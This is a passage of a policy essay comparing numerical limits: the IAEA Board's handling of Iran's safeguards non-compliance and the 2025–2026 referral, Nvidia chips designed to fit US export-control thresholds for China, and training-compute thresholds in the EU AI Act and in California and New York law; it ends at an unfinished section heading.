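The UN Secretariat accepted the notice, told all member states that the sanctions were back and restored the online lists of sanctioned people and companies. The sanctions were legally in force for most governments, but Iran and two permanent members of the Council, Russia and China, called the procedure "null and void" and said that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October. Security Council Report had noted beforehand that Russia and China might hold up the committee and expert panel that oversee the sanctions. In November the E3 were still urging that both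 bodies be allowed to start work "without any hindrance".

### The IAEA Board and "non-compliance"

The Board's power comes from Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which is separate from the 2015 deal. As an NPT member without nuclear weapons, Iran must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA so that inspectors can check that none goes to weapons. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent broke the 2015 deal, but it did not in itself break the safeguards agreement as long as Iran declared the material.

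Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when a country breaks its safeguards obligations. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the country to remedy any non-compliance that it finds, and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Statute does not say how serious a failure has to be. In the early 2000s the Board considered undeclared nuclear work in four countries:

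| Country | Undeclared work | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Enrichment, uranium conversion and plutonium experiments over 18 years | Deplored the breaches in November 2003, found non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006 |
| Libya | Imports of uranium and centrifuges for a weapons programme | Found non-compliance in March 2004 and reported it to the Security Council for information only |
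| South Korea | Laser enrichment of a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and separation of less than a gram of plutonium | Expressed "serious concern" in November 2004, with no finding |
| Egypt | Unreported uranium and thorium, and experiments with small amounts of both | Discussed the failures in early 2005, with no finding |

The amounts of material partly explain the difference. South Korea's experiments could not have produced a bomb, and the Board noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of the work continuing. South Korea had also disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated with inspectors. But cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, because Libya had given up its programme voluntarily and the Board still found it in non-compliance. South Korea had also enriched some uranium to a far higher level than Iran had.

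Diplomacy also affected when the Board found Iran in non-compliance. In 2003 the Board already knew about most of the conduct behind the finding, but it held back for nearly two years while the E3 negotiated a suspension of enrichment. It made the finding after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005.

A finding of non-compliance obliges the Board to report the case to the Security Council, so members who do not want a referral have a reason to avoid the finding. A rule that any undeclared material counts as non-compliance would be more consistent, but it would send the Council cases involving a forgotten sample or a bookkeeping error. The Board could have found South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance and reported them for information only, as it did with Libya. Because it did not, Iran could argue that the standard was political.

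### From the finding of June 2025 to the referral of September 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material amounted to non-compliance. These failures were largely separate from Iran's breaches of the deal's limits. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared places, and Iran had given no technically credible explanation. The director general concluded that three of these sites had belonged to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In the resolution, the Board raised Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium only as a further concern.

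The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It put off its report to the Security Council, deciding to "address the timing and content" later. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and 11 members abstained, according to DW, while two did not vote, which leaves 19 in favour. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade the centrifuges at Fordow.

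Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. Israel must have prepared the operation well before the vote, so the finding could have affected its timing at most. The IAEA had planned to inspect the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started.

The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2025, before the bombing. The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" the failures that the 2025 resolution had already found to be non-compliance. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and links it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing. The finding could not have been about that refusal, which came later.

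The Board postponed its report to the Security Council for almost 15 months, passing up opportunities in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The Quad (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) described these delays in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), calling the report a "mandatory obligation" but saying that members had wanted to give Iran time to change course. Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the Board did pass a resolution in November urging Iran to cooperate, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume.

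On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says one member could not vote because it was behind with its payments. It was the first such report on Iran since 2006, and by then Iran and the United States had been at war for more than six months.

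In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that Article XII.C required credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. But the Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to cooperate, and that finding did not depend on showing that Iran had diverted anything.

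Najafi also argued that the war made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. This is a serious defence for some of the period after June 2025, but it does not apply to the earlier failures on which the finding rested, or explain why Iran withheld information about where its uranium was. The Quad's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) replied that, according to the IAEA, no current technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspections.

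The referral did not impose sanctions, and this time Russia and China could veto any new ones. It may still have some value as a record, but it has had little practical effect on inspections so far. In late September President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. But on 13 November the IAEA reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It has also been unable to check the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that it estimates Iran had before the June 2025 attacks.

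### What the delay gained and what it cost

A fixed trigger would have served the E3 badly in the deal's early years. If any excess had restored the sanctions, the deal could have collapsed in early 2016 over a small surplus of heavy water. In July 2019 the same rule would have brought back UN sanctions on Iran, which had kept to the limits for a year after the United States left. By holding back, the E3 helped keep the wider inspections going until February 2021, and there was still a deal for negotiators to try to revive that spring. The talks failed, but the E3 could not have known that when they chose to wait.

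The case for waiting was much weaker after August 2022, because by then Iran had refused the second compromise text, the wider inspections had ended and Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium was growing. The E3 still had to consider Iran's threat to leave the NPT. That threat may have been partly a bluff, since Iran was still a member a year after the sanctions returned, and Najafi told the Board that it had "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations. But Iran might have acted differently in 2022, when its enrichment plants were intact and it had more to gain from leaving.

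Earlier sanctions also might not have stopped the enrichment. Iran had kept enriching under the same six resolutions before 2015, and from 2018 it expanded its programme under heavy American sanctions. The E3 may therefore have lost less by waiting than the growth of the stockpile suggests. But they also gained little by holding the threat of sanctions in reserve, since it did not deter Iran from enriching to 20 and then 60 per cent.

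The E3 gave notice when their power to do so was about to expire, not in response to any of Iran's steps. Everyone had known the expiry date since 2015. Until it approached, the E3 could always put off the decision for another few months, and Iran could reasonably expect them to.

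## AI chips designed to fall under American export limits

Iran exceeded its limits openly, and other governments argued over how to respond. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, has instead designed chips that stay within its own government's limits on exports to China.

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip works on part of the problem and constantly exchanges results with the others, so its computing speed and the speed of its links both matter. The first American export limits were based on these two speeds.

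### The limits of October 2022

The controls began in August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, in China. The letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed.

On 7 October the Commerce Department made this a general rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave the aim as restricting China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. The Bureau would presume that most licence applications should be denied. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of these limits:

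- processing performance of 4,800, counted as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation;
- a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over all its connections, other than those to memory chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

| Chip | Processing performance | Link to other AI chips | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
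| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800, which replaced it in China | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | About 16,000 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800, which replaced it in China | About 16,000 | 400 GB/s | No |

Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* describes the link as the only difference between the A800 and the A100. The H100's performance follows from a specification in 3DTested's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed*. An early report, Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*, put the H800's link speed at only 300 GB/s.

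Nvidia had the A800 in production by the third quarter of 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. The company could move that fast because the August letter had already used much the same thresholds. A spokesperson said that the chip "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, as techyes (2022) reported. Programmability mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s.

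The A800's total data rate, including its ordinary 64 GB/s server connection, was 464 GB/s, which was not especially close to the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban on Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia was saving room for a 500 GB/s version the following year, which would also have been lawful, with a total of 564 GB/s. A chip only had to stay under one of the two limits, on data rate or on processing performance, so Nvidia could cut the link speed by a third and keep all of the processing performance. Designers of treaty cruisers, by contrast, had to trade armour against guns to stay under a single limit.

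The slower link was expected to make the A800 much less effective in a supercomputer, but just as good for simple tasks. A year later, the Bureau concluded that chips below its limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Later events support that conclusion. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones of the time, which it said it had trained on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers did considerable work to get around the slow links.

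### The new formula of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was dropping the data rate as a test. A chip would now need a licence if it exceeded either a limit on performance or a new limit on performance density, according to the Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. The performance limit stayed at 4,800, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

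The full rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defines the two measures as follows:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Performance density = total processing performance / applicable die area

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can theoretically perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the computation in a neural network. The formula counts each step as two operations because manufacturers do, so the speed on a datasheet is usually already 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. A chip typically handles twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. The die area, in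 square millimetres, covers the chip's processing silicon that uses modern three-dimensional transistors.

For the A800, Lenovo's guide lists 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits:

624 × 8 = 4,992

312 × 16 = 4,992

When the results differ, the highest one counts. The guide also lists speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the formula excludes these. The A800 therefore scored 4,992, which was 4 per cent over the performance limit of 4,800. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density was 4,992 / 826, or 6.04, just over the new limit of 5.92. The H800 scored more than three times the performance limit. Both chips had always exceeded 4,800 and had fallen outside the rule only because they did not meet its data-rate condition.

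The Bureau added performance density to stop companies from selling larger numbers of smaller chips that together would be as powerful. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half. Each half would score 2,496, well under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 6.04. The new rule covers any data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. Quarter-sized chips, at 1,248 each, would fall outside the rule, but a buyer would need four to replace each A100 and would have to connect them all.

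The Bureau created a band below these limits in which sellers had to notify it before exporting a data-centre chip to China. The government then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The band covered chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. This gave the government discretion over chips just under the fixed limits, where the redesigned chips were likely to appear.

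### The H20

Nvidia's next three chips for China fell just below the notification band. The scores here follow from their published speeds and die areas.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Nearest limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Performance of 1,600 | 3.5% |

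Three chips are too few for a statistical test of bunching. But each sits close to a different edge of a complicated boundary, which is hard to attribute to chance, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the American limits. The bottom of the notification band became the effective limit, as happens with a fixed margin of tolerance in a nuclear test limit.

The H20 calculates at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But the 2023 formula did not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 reads 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100, and it kept the full 900 GB/s link.

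Memory bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chips have to read most or all of the model from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Reading a 70-gigabyte model once takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. Serving one user, the H20 can therefore produce at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48. A chip that serves many users at once can use each reading for all of them, so calculation speed matters more and the H100 is faster.

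Running AI models became more important after the Bureau wrote its formula. From late 2024, companies released models that reason at length before answering and so need far more computing power per answer. The H20 was better suited to running models than to the work the Bureau had been trying to prevent.

### Letters and a warning

The Bureau said in its 2023 announcement that it could also use the licensing process to take "party-specific actions". It can tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once and does not have to follow a published formula.

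After the letter of August 2022, the government used this power against Nvidia at least twice more. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect after 30 days, and the Bureau had explained that a long delay lets Chinese buyers stockpile. Within a week it told Nvidia that the new requirement applied immediately to the A800, the H800 and several other chips. Lenovo had withdrawn the A800 from sale by 26 October. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

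The April letter closed a gap in the formula without a new rule, but it came late. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the very next day. Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024, and sales continued until the next administration stopped them, about 16 months after the warning. Raimondo may not have meant chips like the H20. A few days after the warning, she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful. Either way, by the end of 2024 Nvidia had little reason to fear the warning.

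### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The administration's ban on the H20 began in April 2025 and lasted three months. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. The H200 was nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the Bureau's measure.

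The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 still needs a licence. But officials now review applications to export chips from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The criteria thus also include memory bandwidth, which the 2023 formula left out.

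The government evidently set the new limits to fit an existing chip. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, scores about 20,900, close to the new limits, and AMD was already selling it more than a year before the rule. The government probably did the same in 2022, when it set the limit at 4,800, just below the A100's score. A chip's closeness to a limit is evidence of threshold-hugging only if its designers knew about the limit first.

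The 2026 rule also makes it harder to design a new chip to fit its terms. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published it, much as SALT II compared missiles with those tested by a fixed date. An exporter must also show that the combined total processing performance of the units sent to China is no more than half that of the units of the same product it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its permitted total would be zero.

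This rule limits quantity, which the earlier chip rules did not, but the limit applies to each product separately and grows with American sales. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, which would have as much processing performance as about 3.3 million H20s. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that the buyer is not a military user. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the sales are also subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

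Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) notes that Washington had already approved sales. China was by then deciding import licences case by case, and in August it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American allowance was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

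According to reports in November, American officials had been using their discretion generously. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm to assemble H200 servers, and that the firm had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

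The same month, the department closed another gap, which had let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on restricted chips they could not buy. Megaspeed, for example, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies. Since 2023 the United States had required a licence to export such chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, and it confirmed this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But that requirement applied to exports of chips, and Chinese customers of a foreign data centre were only renting computing time.

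The new rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The Bureau's press release said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* took this to mean Commerce had resisted it to the end.

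### Whether the limits failed

One reading is that the limits failed because they were precisely defined. Nvidia knew which features the government measured, and twice designed chips that met the limits while keeping valuable features the government did not measure. The Bureau took a year to restrict the A800 and the H800, and Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought. Nvidia then sold the H20 for more than a year.

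The other reading is that the limits worked as intended. The Bureau said in 2023 that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", and Raimondo wanted Nvidia to keep selling weaker chips. On this view, a chip just under the limit is a success, much like a cruiser that really displaces 9,990 tons.

The second reading fits the H20 much better than the A800. The 2022 rule left the performance of Nvidia's best lawful chip for China unchanged, at about 16,000. The 2023 rule cut it by 85 per cent, to 2,368, though the limit was just as exact. The 2022 rule failed mainly because it was incomplete, as a chip could escape it by reducing only its link speed. The 2023 rule greatly reduced the chips' value for training models, but reduced their value for running models much less.

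The 2022 rule's precise limits still made its gaps easier to exploit. If the government had instead banned chips "useful for training advanced AI", Nvidia could not have been sure that the A800 was lawful. But other sellers would have been unsure too, and companies had already complained that the rule was complex enough to make cautious firms give up legitimate sales.

### How far the comparison with treaties goes

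Nvidia is subject to American law. It publishes its chips' speeds, and the Bureau uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so Nvidia and the Bureau have had no dispute like the one over Soviet missiles. Nvidia also wants to keep selling and has much to lose from an open breach. China has made no promise to respect the limits, and some buyers evade them altogether. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China.

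The United States also writes these rules alone, so it could drop the limit on data rate, add one on memory bandwidth or write to Nvidia without consulting other countries. It relaxed the limits in 2025 and 2026 in the same way. Revising a treaty would normally require the parties to agree, and that would include a treaty capping the number of AI chips. If China had been a party to the 2022 limits, it could have refused the new formula and gone on buying H800s.

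## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The American chip rules use numbers to restrict what companies may sell, while the European Union's AI Act uses one to trigger extra duties. A developer may train as large a model as it likes, but it normally takes on those duties once the training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act applies this threshold to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. It presumes that one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The provider, usually the company that developed the model and offers it in Europe, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

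An H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 5.6 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, renting it would cost about $11 million. A leading developer spends far more than this on a model, so the companies that can realistically choose whether to cross the threshold are mostly smaller or thriftier ones.

### A presumption that either side can challenge

A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the official text as amended to July 2026, lets the provider argue in that notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

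The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will judge such arguments. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or that the model poses no systemic risk despite matching them. It cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports the second kind of argument by closely reading the Act as requiring that a model both have high-impact capabilities and meet a separate definition of systemic risk.

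"High-impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, so the required level rises as those models improve. A model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have a good case for exemption a few years later. The compute threshold itself stays the same unless the Commission changes it. The Commission has that power partly because better algorithms make the threshold outdated, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

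Below the line, the Commission has to make the case. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
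- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences;
- results on tests of capability, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the European market, presumed high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

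A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

This arrangement makes staying just under the threshold a less reliable way to avoid regulation than it was for Nvidia in 2022, when a chip just under the limit needed no licence. It resembles the notification band in the 2023 chip rule, except that a provider at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to tell the Commission that its model exists.

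### What counts as training

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which under the guidelines includes all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run, called pre-training, and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
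| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs this one learns from |
| Any other computing that directly changes the parameters | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Research whose only contribution is what people learn from it |

A provider can calculate the total in two ways. It can count chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

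where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the share of that speed actually used. Or it can work from the design of the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

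The provider's best estimate of training compute must be accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The Commission says the margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute, particularly before training is complete. Like the tolerance for nuclear tests, the margin makes it hard to distinguish an honest mistake near the limit from a self-serving one.

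In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission explains that every version a provider develops from the same pre-training run counts as the same model, even if the company sells it under a new name. Compute is counted cumulatively, so each round of further training adds to the model's total, and one provider cannot treat a series of upgrades as separate small models. Counting versions as one model can also help the provider, because models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A later release built on the same pre-training run as one of those models may still benefit from the delay.

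The Commission treats changes by another company more leniently. That company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, and the new provider takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. Only its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data can be limited to the modification. The Commission chose a proportion because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It expected few modifications to reach a third at first. SALT II measured every change to a missile against the missile as it was on a fixed date, but the guidelines have no equivalent rule for a model that several companies modify in turn. The Commission could still step in under the general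 test of a "significant change" in capability or risk.

### The 10²⁶ thresholds in California and New York

Two American states have chosen a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden used the same figure in an October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The law covers a company once it starts training with the intention of using that much compute. Before releasing the model, the company must publish a report on its intended uses and limits. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company with more than $500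 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The amended law keeps the 10²⁶ figure but replaces the computing-cost test with California's revenue test. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

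| | EU | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Second numerical test | None | $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties | $500 million in revenue |
| Can a developer above the line contest it? | Yes | No special procedure | No special procedure |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |

The state thresholds are closer to a pure bright-line limit. California officials cannot add a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations to the list. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the state would have to change the law to cover it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature can then decide whether to act.

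### What a count of training can leave out

Training compute is only one ingredient of a model's capability. A count can miss three others, and the laws deal with them differently.

The first is later fine-tuning, which may use little computing and still change what a model can do. The EU and California both add a developer's own later training to the total. California's law is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. It counts the original training run as well as the changes "the developer applies", which could make a company with a modest project responsible for a frontier model. The EU's one-third rule avoids that result but leaves more modifications uncovered.

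A model can also learn from the outputs of a more capable one, a process called distillation. It may then perform better than its own training compute would suggest. The EU counts the computing used to generate private training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the more capable model. California's definition does not mention distillation, but New York's 2025 version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That clause would have covered some models far below 10²⁶ operations, but a regulator would first have had to establish where their training data came from.

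Finally, a developer can let a finished model do more computing, called inference, each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference. The H20 exposed a similar gap in the chip rules after reasoning models made inference more important.

The EU's designation power can partly cover all three, because the Commission may consider test results, autonomy and tools as well as compute. California has no equivalent power, so its law relies on the compute count alone.

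### Whether developers are staying under the lines

Many developers are plainly not staying below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. But leading companies could hardly compete below that level, so we can infer little from their behaviour about whether other developers are staying below it.

As a first check, the table applies the Commission's second formula to seven well-known open models whose developers have published the necessary figures. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the table counts only those parameters.

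| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
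| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The five models below the line show no sign of bunching. They are spread over a wide range, and none is within 20 per cent of the line. The sizes of the two closest also have an explanation other than the threshold. Meta had released a 70-billion-parameter Llama in July 2023, and Alibaba a 72-billion-parameter Qwen that November, both before EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December. However, seven prominent models are not a representative sample, and the estimates leave out fine-tuning and synthetic data. Adding 27 per cent more compute would put Qwen2.5-72B over the line.

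The two official methods can also give very different results when an outsider uses them. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 70B took 7 million H100 chip-hours to train. Meta knows how close to peak speed the chips ran, but outsiders have to guess. If we assume half of peak speed, as the Commission does in its worked examples, the first formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is twice the estimate in the table and puts the model above the threshold instead of below it.

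Estimates for closed models are more uncertain, because companies seldom publish parameter or token counts. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Even if many developers had deliberately stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimates would barely show bunching below the 10²⁵ threshold. If nine out of ten estimates were within a factor of 3 of the truth, about 21 per cent would fall between 7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 19 per cent would fall in the band just above the threshold that is equally wide on a log scale.

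Even a real cluster of models near a threshold could mislead, because regulators may have set the threshold to match existing models. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Of the eight models it examined, five used between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission had picked the number to match the models, and no developer had aimed for that range. American officials similarly set their first chip limit just below the A100.

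Developers also have ordinary reasons to stop below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and most customers do not need the largest. Chinese companies have had trouble buying chips. Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it was getting better returns from improving a smaller model after pre-training. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before California enacted its threshold. Because small models are more common than large ones, we should also expect somewhat more models just below any threshold than just above it.

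The public data therefore cannot show whether developers are deliberately keeping models just under the thresholds, but the Commission could find out. Providers of general-purpose models, except those of some open models, must document their training compute and supply the figures on request. The Commission could collect figures for every model between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and compare those planned before December 2023 with those planned later. Models not offered in Europe would make a useful comparison group, since their developers have no reason to stay under the EU's threshold. If models in this range were otherwise equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, nine or more in a sample of ten would fall below it by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Dated training plans would be better evidence, because they could show whether a company had cut a run short after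 calculating its final compute. All of this would depend on figures that developers report themselves, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies as a common weakness of compute thresholds.

### The unused power to designate

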